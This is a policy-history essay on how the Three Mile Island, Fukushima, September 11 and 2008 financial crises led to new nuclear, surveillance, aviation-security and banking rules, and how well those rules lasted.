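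Congress was also divided over the details. Many members worried that the emergency planning rule would let a state block a reactor by refusing to prepare a plan. In July 1979 the Senate voted three times on whether to let the NRC prepare plans for unwilling states, and the proposal narrowly failed each time. The NRC then went ahead without this power. Most of the response to Three Mile Island did not come through statutes. An accident can evidently lead to many binding rules without much legislation, as long as an agency can act alone.

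### From Carter to Reagan

Democrats held the presidency and both chambers of Congress from the accident until January 1981. The NRC had adopted its action plan and the emergency planning rule by then, so electoral turnover caused neither. Party control also matters less at the NRC than in Congress, since by law no more than three of the five commissioners can belong to the same party.

The approaching election influenced the White House. Carter's advisers feared that Senator Edward Kennedy or Governor Jerry Brown of California would use opposition to nuclear power against him in the 1980 Democratic primaries. This gave Carter a reason to respond firmly to the Kemeny report, though the price of oil was a reason not to restrict nuclear power too much.

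Ronald Reagan, who took office in January 1981, supported nuclear power much more strongly than his predecessor. That October he blamed excessive regulation for the industry's problems and called for faster licensing. Yet the NRC continued to enforce the action plan under the chairman he appointed. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* argues that safety standards became increasingly strict between 1979 and 1985, a period that covers both administrations.

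The NRC made it harder to add new rules. From 1985 it had to show that most new requirements for existing plants would make them substantially safer and were worth the cost. In 1987 it weakened the power states had gained over licensing. New York had refused to take part in emergency planning for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, and Massachusetts had done the same for the Seabrook plant across its border in New Hampshire. The NRC decided that it could assume state officials would help in a real emergency, whatever they said beforehand. The Reagan administration thus kept the requirement for an emergency plan but stopped states from using it as a veto. Shoreham received its full-power licence in April 1989, but its owner had already agreed with the state to close it, and did so two months later.

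### Durability since 2023

Much of the system is still in place. At least two NRC inspectors work full time at each plant, and operators rehearse their emergency plans several times a year. However, the rules have begun to loosen. In 2023 the NRC allowed smaller emergency zones for small and advanced reactors if an accident would release little radiation. In July 2024 President Biden signed the ADVANCE Act, which had passed the House 393 to 13 and the Senate 88 to 2. The act left the main safety requirements unchanged but reduced fees for developers of advanced reactors. It also required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that the agency would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power.

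President Trump went further in an executive order of 23 May 2025. He told the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider the assumption, used to set its radiation limits, that even very small doses carry some risk. He also called for a wholesale revision of the agency's regulations, with proposals due in February 2026 and final rules by 23 November 2026. In June 2025 he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, before Hanson's term ended.

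This revision is the most serious threat to the post-accident rules since the NRC adopted them. It followed a change of party in the White House, but both parties had pushed for faster licensing and passed the ADVANCE Act almost unanimously. The rules are also vulnerable because the NRC adopted them without Congress and can repeal most of them the same way. Even so, they lasted more than four decades before a president ordered such a revision.

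### The same accident seen from three countries

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami disabled the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Governments learned of the accident at the same time, so differences in their responses must come mainly from their own circumstances.

Germany's response was the most dramatic. In the autumn of 2010, Chancellor Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition had extended the lives of the country's reactors by an average of 12 years, reversing much of a 2002 law in which a government of Social Democrats and Greens had arranged to phase out nuclear power. Three days after the accident, Merkel suspended the extension, and the next day the government announced that the seven oldest reactors would close temporarily. On 30 June, with the same chancellor and coalition still in office, the federal parliament voted by 513 to 79 to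 close every reactor by the end of 2022. The president signed the law on 31 July, 142 days after the tsunami.

However, Merkel suspended the extension shortly before an election in Baden-Württemberg, a large state that her party had governed since 1953. The party lost the state on 27 March to a coalition led by the Greens. Merkel said that Fukushima had changed her view of the risks. But the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a Munich newspaper, reported leaked minutes of a meeting at which her economics minister had apparently told business leaders that the coming state elections had influenced the decision. He said that the minutes were wrong. Merkel made the phase-out permanent after the vote, so the accident and the election could each have contributed to the change in policy.

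The United States and France kept nearly all their reactors. In February 2012 the NRC approved the construction of two reactors in Georgia, its first construction approval in more than three decades. A month later it ordered every plant to prepare equipment that could cool the fuel if normal power failed. France's regulator also required stronger emergency systems. François Hollande, a Socialist who won the French presidency in May 2012, had promised to cut the nuclear share of electricity from about 75 percent to 50 percent by 2025. Parliament made this a legal target in 2015, but his successor's government postponed it, and parliament abolished it in 2023.

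Unlike the other two countries, Germany had a powerful antinuclear movement, which the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 had strengthened, and a Green party that could take votes from the government. It also had a ready-made proposal in the 2002 law. The phase-out survived a change of government. Germany's last three reactors closed on 15 April 2023 under a Social Democratic chancellor, who had kept them running for a few extra months during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

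## Aviation security and surveillance law after September 11

On 11 September 2001, nineteen hijackers seized four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. President George W. Bush signed two major laws in response. The USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, became law on 26 October, 45 days after the attacks. The Aviation and Transportation Security Act, which moved the screening of airline passengers from private companies to a new federal agency, followed on 19 November, 69 days after the attacks. Both came faster than even the 1962 drug amendments, which had taken 87 days. But the two laws mostly gave the government more powers and more work, and they imposed fewer duties on private companies than the drug and nuclear rules had.

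### The PATRIOT Act

Attorney General John Ashcroft gave congressional leaders the Justice Department's proposal on 19 September. Congress changed it substantially, according to *The USA PATRIOT Act* (Doyle, 2002), a legal analysis for members of Congress. The final law let investigators with a court order record the addresses on emails, as they already could with telephone numbers, and made such orders valid nationwide.

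The law also loosened the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which a secret court approves wiretaps of suspected spies and terrorists. Officials previously had to certify that gathering foreign intelligence was "the purpose" of a wiretap. The Justice Department asked Congress to change this to "a purpose", and Congress chose "a significant purpose", so a wiretap could now also serve a criminal investigation. Section 215 let the FBI ask the same court for business records of any kind. Previously, the FBI could seek records from only a few types of business, such as motels and car rental firms.

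The Senate skipped the stage at which a committee normally revises a bill line by line. Patrick Leahy, the Democrat who chaired the Judiciary Committee, told colleagues on 9 October that he had accepted some proposals despite misgivings, to preserve national unity (Congressional Record's *The Uniting and Strengthening America Act of 2001* (2001)). The House committee did revise its bill and approved it unanimously, but Republican leaders substituted a different text before the vote. The final version passed the House by 357 to 66 and the Senate by 98 to 1. The Nation later wrote that almost nobody had had time to read the 342-page bill.

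Sceptics won a sunset clause, under which 16 of the surveillance provisions would expire on 31 December 2005 unless Congress renewed them. Some of the resistance to permanent powers came from Republicans. According to Leahy's account, reported by WNYC Studios, a White House representative demanded the removal of the clause at a meeting on 17 October, and Dennis Hastert, the Republican Speaker of the House, told the representative to shut up or get out.

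### Proposals that had failed before

Many of the powers had been proposed before. In 1995, after a bomb in Oklahoma City killed 168 people, Senator Joseph Lieberman proposed letting the government use emergency wiretaps in terrorism cases. Leahy reminded the Senate in 2001 that most Republicans had voted to defeat this amendment. Ashcroft, then a senator, was one of them. Orrin Hatch, another Republican, had said he did not think Congress should expand the wiretap laws any further. In 2001 Ashcroft asked for broader powers than Lieberman had, and Hatch urged the Senate to skip the committee stage.

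The rules on banks had a similar history. In 1999, federal regulators withdrew a rule that would have formally required banks to know their customers, after what the Congressional Research Service's *Money Laundering* calls an unprecedented number of comments. A House committee recommended a bill against international money laundering in 2000, but Phil Gramm, the Republican who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, opposed it and it died. Senator Carl Levin, a Democrat, introduced another bill on 3 August 2001, with support from both parties. Its main elements included a ban on American banks serving foreign "shell" banks, which have no physical presence anywhere (Zagaris 2001, *U.S. Introduces Anti-Money Laundering Bill*).

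By then Gramm no longer chaired the committee. Senator James Jeffords of Vermont had left the Republican Party that spring, which gave Democrats control of the Senate in June. The new chairman, Paul Sarbanes, was a co-sponsor of Levin's bill. The committee, with Gramm still its senior Republican, unanimously approved a money-laundering bill on 4 October that became part of the PATRIOT Act. The attacks probably changed more votes than the new chairman did, but a hostile chairman could have delayed or weakened the bill.

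### Who should screen passengers

Before the attacks, airlines were responsible for screening passengers and hired security companies to do it. The pay was so low that screeners could often earn more in the airport's restaurants, as the Los Angeles Times' *House Passes GOP-Backed Air Security Bill* reported. In June 2000, government auditors had found that screeners were not good enough at detecting dangerous objects.

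The Senate voted 100 to 0 on 11 October to make airport screeners federal employees under the Justice Department. Bush and House Republicans wanted tighter federal supervision but also wanted to let the president keep private contractors. The Congressional Research Service's *Selected Aviation Security Legislation in the Aftermath of the September 11 Attack* sets out the arguments. Supporters of a federal workforce said that profit-driven contractors had performed poorly for years and that only federal officers would restore public confidence. Opponents warned that a federal bureaucracy would be costly, might be no more effective, and would make it hard to dismiss bad screeners. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulated airline security, estimated that a federal force would need 28,000 people and cost about $1.8 billion a year.

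On 1 November the House rejected the Senate's version by 218 votes to 214, then passed the Republican bill by 286 to 139. On 16 November it approved a compromise by 410 to 9. The compromise created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) within the Transportation Department, as House Republicans had proposed, and gave it a year to put federal screeners in all but five commercial airports, as the Senate had wanted. Airports with federal screeners could apply to return to contractors two years after that. The act also expanded the force of armed air marshals and required stronger cockpit doors and screening of all checked baggage.

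It is unclear how much the private screeners were to blame for the attacks. FAA rules allowed passengers to carry knives with blades under four inches, so the hijackers could have brought such knives through a checkpoint without any screener breaking the rules. The most contested part of the law therefore addressed a real weakness that may not have been decisive in the attacks.

### What earlier air disasters had prepared

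Birkland (2004), in *The World Changed Today*, found that the attacks opened a policy window mainly for ideas that already existed. Roger Cobb and David Primo reached a similar conclusion about airports in *The Plane Truth*, a book on how plane crashes affect policy. They wrote that the changes after September 11 were unprecedented in scope and speed, but that none of the issues was new to the political agenda.

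Two earlier disasters had already put aviation security on the policy agenda. In December 1988 a suitcase bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and Congress passed an aviation security law in 1990. Then TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island in July 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Cobb and Primo note in their opening chapter, *Plane Crashes and Public Policy*, that 842 Americans died in motor vehicle accidents that same week, and that none of those accidents made the national news. In a poll taken days after the explosion, 83 percent of regular fliers wanted airlines and the government to spend more on safety even if tickets cost more.

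President Clinton responded to the TWA explosion by appointing a commission under Vice President Al Gore. It recommended more machines to detect explosives, a computer system to pick out passengers for closer checks, and federal certification of screening companies. It did not propose a federal screening force. Congress told the FAA to certify the companies in October 1996, but the FAA's certification rule had not taken effect by the September 11 attacks, almost five years later.

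Investigators eventually concluded that TWA Flight 800 had exploded because vapour in a fuel tank ignited, probably after a short circuit. The commission had therefore drafted security measures in response to an accident. The measures were still useful because a bomb in a suitcase remained a real danger, as Lockerbie had shown, but they were aimed mostly at bombs. On September 11 the computer system selected several of the hijackers, but this led mainly to extra precautions with their checked bags, and the hijackers did not need anything in those bags.

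Congress nevertheless required the TSA to screen all checked baggage for explosives by the end of 2002. As with the 1962 efficacy rule, lawmakers passed a ready-made proposal that addressed a different problem from the one that had prompted them to act. Birkland found more innovation in cockpit security, where officials had done less before the attacks exposed an obvious gap.

### Speed and the fear of blame

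Some of the proposals had been drafted years earlier, so their availability cannot fully explain how quickly the laws passed. The attacks also left little to argue about. The FBI published the hijackers' names within three days, whereas investigators took four years to explain why TWA Flight 800 crashed. Millions of people watched the towers collapse on live television, and nobody with influence in Washington defended the people responsible. In the nuclear and drug debates, by contrast, an industry could argue that its products were safe or that its critics were mistaken.

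Legislators also feared a second attack. The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than winning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. In October 2001, legislators faced little risk of blame for backing an unnecessary security measure, but voting against one could have ended their careers if another plane had gone down.

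There is good evidence that politicians reasoned this way. The Los Angeles Times attributed the lopsided final House vote on 1 November partly to Democrats who had just lost on the screeners but did not want to vote against airline security. The day before, their leader, Richard Gephardt, had said that Congress could not "let another day go by" without a bill (PBS NewsHour 2001). Bush opposed federal screeners, but his chief of staff said that Bush would reluctantly sign the Senate's bill if it reached him. Ashcroft called for quick action at daily news conferences, and Leahy complained that members of the administration were blaming Congress for the delay.

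Further shocks kept up the pressure on Congress. Letters containing anthrax reached the Senate in October and closed much of Capitol Hill while leaders were negotiating the PATRIOT Act. On 12 November, while the two chambers were still bargaining over airport screeners, an airliner crashed in Queens, New York, killing 265 people. The crash was an accident, but for some hours many people feared it was an attack.

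### Divided government and the next election

Republicans held the presidency and the House, and Democrats held the Senate, from the attacks until Bush had signed both laws. Electoral turnover therefore cannot explain the timing. The next federal election was also more than eleven months away when he signed the second law, so members of Congress faced less pressure from it than they had from the midterms in 1962.

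A different government would probably have sought many of the same surveillance powers. Clinton had asked for some of them after the Oklahoma City bombing, and Republicans had resisted. Their reversal in 2001 is weaker evidence of the attacks' influence because some may have been more willing to trust a president of their own party with the powers. However, nearly every Senate Democrat also voted to give Bush the powers, which is harder to explain without the attacks.

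Party control had a clearer effect on the screening law. If three members had switched sides in the 218–214 vote, the House would have adopted the Senate's version, which put the screeners under the Justice Department. A Democratic House would almost certainly have done so. The attacks made a federal takeover of airport security likely under either party, but control of the House influenced how far the takeover went and which department ran it.

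An election played a larger part in creating the Department of Homeland Security, which combined the TSA with 21 other agencies. The attacks had put the department on the agenda, but according to Birkland's *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, the Bush administration agreed to it only under political pressure. Bush proposed it in June 2002, and the Senate then deadlocked over how much job protection its employees should have. Republicans campaigned on the delay and won the Senate on 5 November. The election broke the deadlock, and two weeks later the outgoing Senate passed the bill by 90 to 9, largely on Bush's terms, before most of the newly elected senators had taken their seats.

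### What survived

The TSA has lasted, and it still runs screening at nearly all commercial airports. About 20, the largest of which is San Francisco, have chosen private contractors under its supervision. In 2025 two Republican senators introduced a bill to abolish the agency, but similar proposals have made little progress over the years. Governments have changed the screeners' terms of employment more easily than the agency itself. The TSA barred screeners from collective bargaining in 2003, under Bush, and allowed it in 2011, under Barack Obama. In March 2025 the Trump administration moved to end collective bargaining again, and the union sued.

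The surveillance powers have had a less settled history because of the sunset clause. The difficulty of passing legislation normally protects an existing law, but it makes a law with a sunset clause more likely to lapse, because Congress has to act to keep it.

The first renewal mostly favoured the government. In March 2006, when Republicans controlled the presidency and both chambers, Congress made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent. The Department of Justice welcomed this in a letter to the negotiators, but objected to new limits on the other two, section 215 and a provision on "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect from one telephone to another. A sunset clause forces legislators to vote, but doesn't ensure that they are well informed. *The Patriot Act and the Surveillance Society* notes that the administration gave Congress almost none of the details it needed to judge whether the powers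 worked.

Congress set new expiry dates for the two remaining provisions and for a 2004 power to monitor suspected terrorists with no known link to a foreign group. Obama signed extensions of all three in 2010 and 2011. In June 2013, newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency. The documents showed that the agency had used section 215 to collect records of most Americans' telephone calls, including the numbers and times but not the conversations.

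Reform took nearly two years and came only when the powers were about to expire. The three provisions lapsed on 1 June 2015, and the next day Obama signed the USA FREEDOM Act, which a Republican Congress had passed. The Act restored the provisions until December 2019 but ended the bulk collection. From then on, telephone companies kept the records, and the government needed a court order tied to a specific person, account or device to search them. The deadline gave critics leverage because members of Congress who wanted to keep the powers needed a new law too.

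After a short extension, the three provisions expired again on 15 March 2020. By May both chambers had passed bills to renew them, the House by 278 to 136 and the Senate by 80 to 16, but the bills differed. President Trump then threatened a veto, and the House abandoned the effort. Section 215 reverted to its narrower pre-2001 form, except for investigations that had already begun. Five years later Congress still had not revived the provisions. The lapse owed more to the sunset clause than to a collapse in support, since large majorities in both chambers had voted for some kind of renewal.

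Most of the PATRIOT Act remains in force, including the 14 provisions that Congress made permanent in 2006 and others that never had an expiry date, such as the authority to search a home and tell the occupant later. The Act's most disputed power over records is no longer in force.

### Whether the measures were worth their cost

Critics of laws passed this quickly argue that they are poorly aimed. John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer, made the most detailed case in *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011) and related articles. They estimated that by 2009 the United States was spending $75 billion a year more on domestic security than before the attacks, and asked how many attacks would justify it. In simplified form, their calculation is:

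N = C / (L × r)

C is the extra annual spending, L is the loss from one successful attack, and r is the share of those losses the spending prevents. N is the number of attacks a year that would have to succeed without the extra spending for its benefits to equal its cost. They set r at 45 percent, which they considered generous. For an attack like the failed car bombing of Times Square in 2010, with an assumed loss of $100 million, N is 1,667 a year, or more than four a day.

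Defenders of the spending reply that it was meant to prevent catastrophes, not car bombs. The result depends heavily on the size of attack assumed. With a loss of $200 billion, roughly that of September 11, the same formula requires about five attacks every six years to justify the spending. For an attack that cost $5 trillion, such as a nuclear explosion in a major city, one every 30 years would be enough. Defenders add that the small number of attacks since 2001 may be partly due to the spending. Mueller and Stewart answered that the plots American authorities had uncovered were mostly small and inept. Neither side can say with much confidence how often a catastrophic attack would otherwise occur, so the calculation does little to settle the disagreement.

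Their comparison of individual measures is more persuasive. In a 2008 article they put the cost of strengthening cockpit doors at $800,000 per life saved and that of air marshals at $180 million. Both figures depend on how many hijackings terrorists would attempt, but their ratio depends only on each measure's price and effectiveness. Cobb and Primo cite a median cost of $23,000 per year of life saved for FAA regulations, or about $920,000 for a person with 40 years left to live. Congress adopted both measures in the same act, although the doors were about as cost-effective as ordinary safety rules and the marshals were far less so.

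In 2015 a leaked summary of tests by government investigators showed that federal screeners had missed mock weapons or explosives in 67 of 70 attempts. This weakens the claim that making screeners federal employees would fix poor screening, though it doesn't prove that private screeners would have done better.

Birkland argued in his article on the homeland security era that the attacks had revealed no great weakness in how American cities and states handled emergencies. Congress nevertheless put the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which helps them after floods and hurricanes, into a department preoccupied with terrorism. He thought this had seriously damaged the country's ability to deal with natural disasters, although the agency had begun to decline before the attacks and Hurricane Katrina might have overwhelmed it anyway.

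### Government powers and duties on companies

The new laws helped airlines more than they regulated them. On 22 September 2001, Bush signed a law that gave airlines $5 billion in cash, offered them up to $10 billion in loan guarantees and limited their liability. The November law relieved them of screening and added a $2.50 security charge to tickets. It also limited the liability of some manufacturers and the owners of the World Trade Center. Senator Ernest Hollings, who had introduced the Senate's version, called the law "an airline stimulus bill" as well as a security measure, according to Government Executive's *Congress passes bill federalizing airport security* (2001). Airlines had to fit stronger cockpit doors, but many had already begun to do so voluntarily, and the government helped to pay.

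The aviation security and surveillance laws passed after September 11 are a poor guide to whether an incident would bring limits on an industry. Most of the surveillance provisions regulated what officials could do rather than what companies could sell. After an attack that used AI, a government could similarly expand its own security powers and leave developers largely alone.

Banks were the main exception. The PATRIOT Act barred them from holding accounts for foreign shell banks and made them examine other foreign accounts more closely. They also had to verify new customers' identities, which revived part of the idea regulators had abandoned in 1999. The Federalist Society's *A Different Perspective of the USA PATRIOT Act Title III* argues that these rules suit drug traffickers better than terrorists, since the September 11 plot cost only about $500,000 and small transfers are hard to detect.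 The criticism is plausible, because the drafters wrote many of the rules to target drug money and foreign corruption. Even so, these duties had no general sunset clause and have outlasted several changes of government. Congress strengthened the money-laundering laws again in January 2021, in a defence bill that it passed over Trump's veto.

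## Financial regulation after the 2008 crisis

Unlike the September 11 laws, the Dodd–Frank Act, the main regulatory law of the 2008 financial crisis, passed after a change in party control. Lehman Brothers, a large investment bank, failed seven weeks before a presidential election in which Democrats won the presidency from Republicans. Either the crisis or the election could explain the act, and the crisis may also have influenced the election.

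### The rescue before the election

Losses on subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with poor credit, spread through the financial system in 2007 and 2008. The subprime market was worth only about $1 trillion. But major firms had bet on it with borrowed money, which multiplied the losses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act* (2010). The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. The Federal Reserve then lent $85 billion to the insurer AIG to keep it from failing too, and investors rushed to withdraw from money market funds after one fund announced losses on Lehman's debt.

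The Bush administration asked Congress for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets from banks. Treasury officials had sketched a similar plan that April, so they already had a rough proposal. The House rejected the rescue by 228 votes to 205 on 29 September, and American share prices fell by about 7 percent that day. The Senate passed a new version two days later by 74 to 25. It kept the rescue but also raised the limit on federal deposit insurance and extended several tax breaks (ThinkAdvisor's *House Passes Rescue Plan* (2008)). The House approved it by 263 to 171 on 3 October, and The Washington Times (2008) reported that President Bush signed it immediately. The enactment lag was 18 days, compared with 45 for the PATRIOT Act.

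House Democrats provided most of the votes for the Republican president's bank rescue bill, backing it 172 to 63, while Republicans opposed it 108 to 91 (ProPublica's *House Vote 681*). Both presidential candidates, John McCain and Barack Obama, voted for it in the Senate. The election was 32 days away when the House voted, and it probably made the rescue harder to pass. Voters disliked giving money to banks, and most House members in close races had opposed the first version. In 1962, by contrast, an approaching election gave legislators a reason to vote for the drug law.

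Like the money for airlines in 2001, the rescue was mainly help for an industry in trouble, and it imposed few duties on banks. Firms that sold assets to the Treasury had to accept limits on executive pay, and Congress set up several bodies to oversee the spending. The power to buy assets would expire at the end of 2009 unless the Treasury extended it, according to a summary on Voteview's *110th Congress > Senate > Vote 655*.

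Most of the new rules came only after a new president took office, but Congress had passed one significant regulatory law earlier in the crisis. In July 2008, after the near-collapse of the investment bank Bear Stearns, Bush signed an act that created a stronger regulator for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that backed much of the mortgage market.

### The rules after the election

Obama won on 4 November 2008 and took office the following January. Democrats had controlled both chambers of Congress since January 2007, so only the presidency changed hands, but the election gave them much larger majorities. The Treasury published its reform plan in June 2009 and sent Congress draft legislation. The House passed a bill in December and the Senate passed its own version in May 2010. Obama signed the final act on 21 July 2010, 674 days after Lehman's failure and 547 days after he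 took office.

The final act stayed close to the White House plan and was in some ways tougher, according to MPR News' *Congress sends Obama sweeping Wall Street bill* (2010). The table lists the act's main new duties and earlier versions of each.

| Provision | Main requirement | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Stress tests | Large banks must undergo yearly tests of whether they could survive a severe recession | The Federal Reserve's tests of 19 banks in early 2009 |
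| Resolution plans | Large firms must explain how they could go bankrupt without endangering the financial system | A commitment by the G20 governments in September 2009 |
| Derivatives clearing | Traders must pass many contracts through a clearing house | A regulator's inquiry in 1998 and the same G20 commitment |
| Volcker rule | Banks may not trade for their own profit, with some exceptions | The 1933 Glass–Steagall Act, which separated commercial from investment banking |
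| Consumer bureau | One agency writes and enforces rules on mortgages, credit cards and other loans | A 2007 article by Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor |

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the risk that a borrower will default. AIG had sold protection against defaults, and when the market fell it could not provide the collateral it owed. A clearing house stands between the two sides of a contract and collects collateral from both, so one side's failure need not ruin the other.

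The act also set up a procedure for closing failing financial firms outside the bankruptcy courts, copied from the one the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) already used for banks. A new council of regulators could place firms other than banks under the Federal Reserve's stricter supervision. Other provisions set mortgage standards, a version of which the House had passed in November 2007, almost a year before Lehman failed.

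The history of derivatives rules is good evidence that the crisis mattered more than which party held the White House. In 1998 the head of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, Brooksley Born, asked whether derivatives that banks traded privately needed more regulation. The Federal Reserve and the Treasury under President Clinton, a Democrat, opposed her. Two years later, Clinton signed a law that exempted most of these contracts. Obama, also a Democrat, appointed several officials from the Clinton administration, but after the crisis his Treasury asked Congress to end much of the exemption.

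No complete bill existed before the crisis. Drug reformers in 1937 and 1961 already had legislation before Congress, while Dodd–Frank's drafters had to combine existing rules, foreign agreements and academic proposals. This probably contributed to the long delay, along with the president's decision to put health care first. Balleisen gives the response to the financial crisis as an example of how slowly such changes happen.

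### A narrow majority in the Senate

The House approved the final act by 237 to 192. Democrats voted for it by 234 to 19 and Republicans against it by 173 to 3 (ProPublica's *House Vote 413*). The Senate passed it by 60 to 39. Three Republicans, Scott Brown, Susan Collins and Olympia Snowe, supported it, and the Los Angeles Times' *Senate passes sweeping financial overhaul legislation* describes their votes as pivotal because Democrats needed 60 votes to end debate. One Democrat, Russell Feingold, voted against it because he considered it too weak.

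Brown had won his Massachusetts seat in a special election in January 2010, after the Democrat Edward Kennedy died. Negotiators dropped a $19 billion charge on large financial firms after Brown objected to it. The election therefore changed the law, even though control of the Senate stayed the same.

The vote split along party lines, whereas the votes on the 1962 drug amendments and the final oil pollution bill were unanimous. This suggests that a Congress with many more Republicans would have passed a weaker law or none, so the larger majorities that Democrats won in 2008 probably mattered independently of the presidency.

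This fits a wider pattern in financial legislation. *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* compares major financial laws that followed crises with those that did not. The crisis laws had far greater regulatory impact and tended to pass in more liberal Congresses with large, united House majorities. They passed more often on party-line votes, under rules that gave the minority little chance to amend them. These results suggest that a crisis and a favourable election reinforce each other, but they do not show how much each contributes, because a crisis can help produce the favourable majority.

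### What McCain might have signed

If McCain had won in 2008, he would almost certainly have faced a Democratic Congress, which would probably have passed some version of financial reform. The main uncertainty is what he would have signed.

The best reason to expect a substantial law is that Republican presidents had signed strict financial laws before. After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act on 30 July 2002. WorldCom had revealed its fraud 35 days earlier. The act made chief executives certify their companies' accounts and created a new regulator for auditors. It passed the House by 423 to 3 and the Senate by 99 to 0.

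In March 2008 Bush's own Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, had also published a plan to reorganise the financial regulators. It recommended merging the weak agency that supervised savings banks into another regulator, which Dodd–Frank later did. Its long-term design included a separate agency to regulate how financial firms treated their customers, so that idea was not confined to Democrats. But Paulson wanted to simplify regulation more than to tighten it, and the plan does not show that he would have supported Dodd–Frank's consumer bureau.

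In 2009, Representative Spencer Bachus introduced a House Republican bill that shared the Democrats' aim of ending bailouts but gave the government less power. It would have closed failing firms through the bankruptcy courts and kept consumer protection inside a merged bank regulator. Opponents of Dodd–Frank's procedure for failing firms argued that officials could use it for what the Congressional Research Service calls "backdoor bailouts" of a firm's favoured creditors.

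McCain voted against Dodd–Frank, but in December 2009 he had joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to restore the separation between commercial and investment banking, a stricter measure than the Volcker rule. His votes while his party was in opposition are an uncertain guide to what he would have done as president. In office, he would have been partly responsible for the recovery, and Republicans in Congress would have had less reason to deny him a success.

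Bush hosted the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, in Washington in November 2008, after Obama's victory but before he took office. They agreed on reforms that included stronger capital standards and clearing for some derivatives. Angela Merkel in Germany and Nicolas Sarkozy in France, both from centre-right parties, were among the strongest supporters of tighter rules. In Britain, a Conservative-led government passed a law in 2013 that made large banks separate their ordinary banking from riskier trading.

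The most important international result was Basel III, a set of standards that banking regulators from the main economies agreed on in 2010. A bank's capital is the money from shareholders that can absorb losses before depositors or other creditors lose anything. Basel III raised the minimum for the highest-quality capital from 2 to 4.5 percent of a bank's assets, weighted by their risk, and added a buffer of 2.5 percent. Banks that use any of the buffer must limit dividends and bonuses. A bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets therefore needed $7 billion of this capital to avoid these limits, compared with $2 billion under the old minimum.

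*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that the international response succeeded partly because central banks, finance ministries and the G20 already existed. All the major economies were also suffering at once, and experts broadly understood how the panic spread. American regulators adopted most of Basel III in 2013 under powers they already had. As with the nuclear rules after Three Mile Island, a new president's appointees could influence the details, but the rules did not require a new majority in Congress.

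A McCain administration would therefore probably have accepted higher capital requirements, stress tests and some form of derivatives clearing. It seems less likely to have approved a consumer bureau with its own funding and a single powerful director. The crisis made stricter bank regulation likely under either party, while the election had more influence on which agency would protect borrowers and how independent it would be.

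### How financial crises change elections

Another problem with treating the crisis and the election as separate causes is that financial crises affect how people vote. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015), the largest study of this effect, compares the results of 827 parliamentary elections in 20 developed democracies between 1870 and 2014 with the dates of 103 banking crises.

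The clearest change was in the vote share of far-right parties, which rose on average by about 30 percent of its pre-crisis level within five years. In a separate comparison of years soon after a crisis with other years, the estimated increase was 4.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 9.5. The estimate for the period since the Second World War was 3.8 points and more precise. Far-left parties made no significant gains.

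Governments also became weaker after crises, especially since the Second World War. Their share of the vote fell, and parliaments divided into more parties. Funke and colleagues found much smaller political effects after ordinary recessions and after deep recessions without a banking crisis. *The political aftermath of financial crises* (2015), their summary for VoxEU, suggests that voters may see a banking crisis as the result of inexcusable policy failures, or may resent bailouts. Most of the political effects of financial crises disappeared within ten years.

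The far-right result is weak evidence about the United States, where two parties win nearly all the seats. The study also covers only House of Representatives elections there, so it leaves out the 2008 presidential election. The finding that governments lose support is more relevant because it could apply in any party system.

McCain was slightly ahead in several national polls shortly before Lehman failed, but Obama soon took a clear lead. But Bush was already very unpopular, and the economy was in recession. Most forecasting models that political scientists published that autumn, using earlier data, predicted an Obama win. The panic may have increased his margin and helped Democrats in Congress without deciding the presidency.

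The next election changed who could make policy. Obama signed Dodd–Frank 104 days before the November 2010 midterms, and his spokesman said Democrats would campaign on it. They lost 63 seats and control of the House. Anger over the bailouts had helped make reform popular, but it also helped the party that opposed the reform. If the Senate had taken six months longer, the act would probably have failed.

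### Ratchet, sine curve and iron law

Three theories make different predictions about what happens to laws like these. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that American government grows by a ratchet: it takes on new powers in a crisis and gives up some of them afterwards, but never returns to its earlier size, because people get used to the new powers and officials and businesses come to depend on them.

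In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Columbia University law professor John Coffee proposed that financial regulation rises and falls in a "regulatory sine curve". In his account, a crisis lets a determined politician pass a strict law. Public attention then fades, regulators write hesitant rules and enforce them weakly, and legislators eventually cut the law back. Coffee considers measures against systemic risk, the danger that one failure will bring down others, especially vulnerable. Even groups that usually represent investors may side with the banks, because safer banks may lend less.

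The industry's influence can continue after a law passes because the rules are so technical. *After Dodd-Frank* argues that financial firms supply many of the concepts and tools that regulators use, which gives the firms power over how a law works in practice. Most voters have little interest in such details. An article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta uses this to explain why strict financial laws are rare and tend to follow a scandal or crisis.

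Roberta Romano, a Yale law professor, agrees that crises produce these laws but thinks they are too hard to remove. Her "iron law", set out in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, has four parts. Congress passes major financial laws in a crisis, before anyone knows much about what went wrong. It therefore adopts ready-made solutions that may not fit the problem well. The laws are bound to have flaws because markets keep changing. But the obstacles that delay new laws also make these laws hard to repeal.

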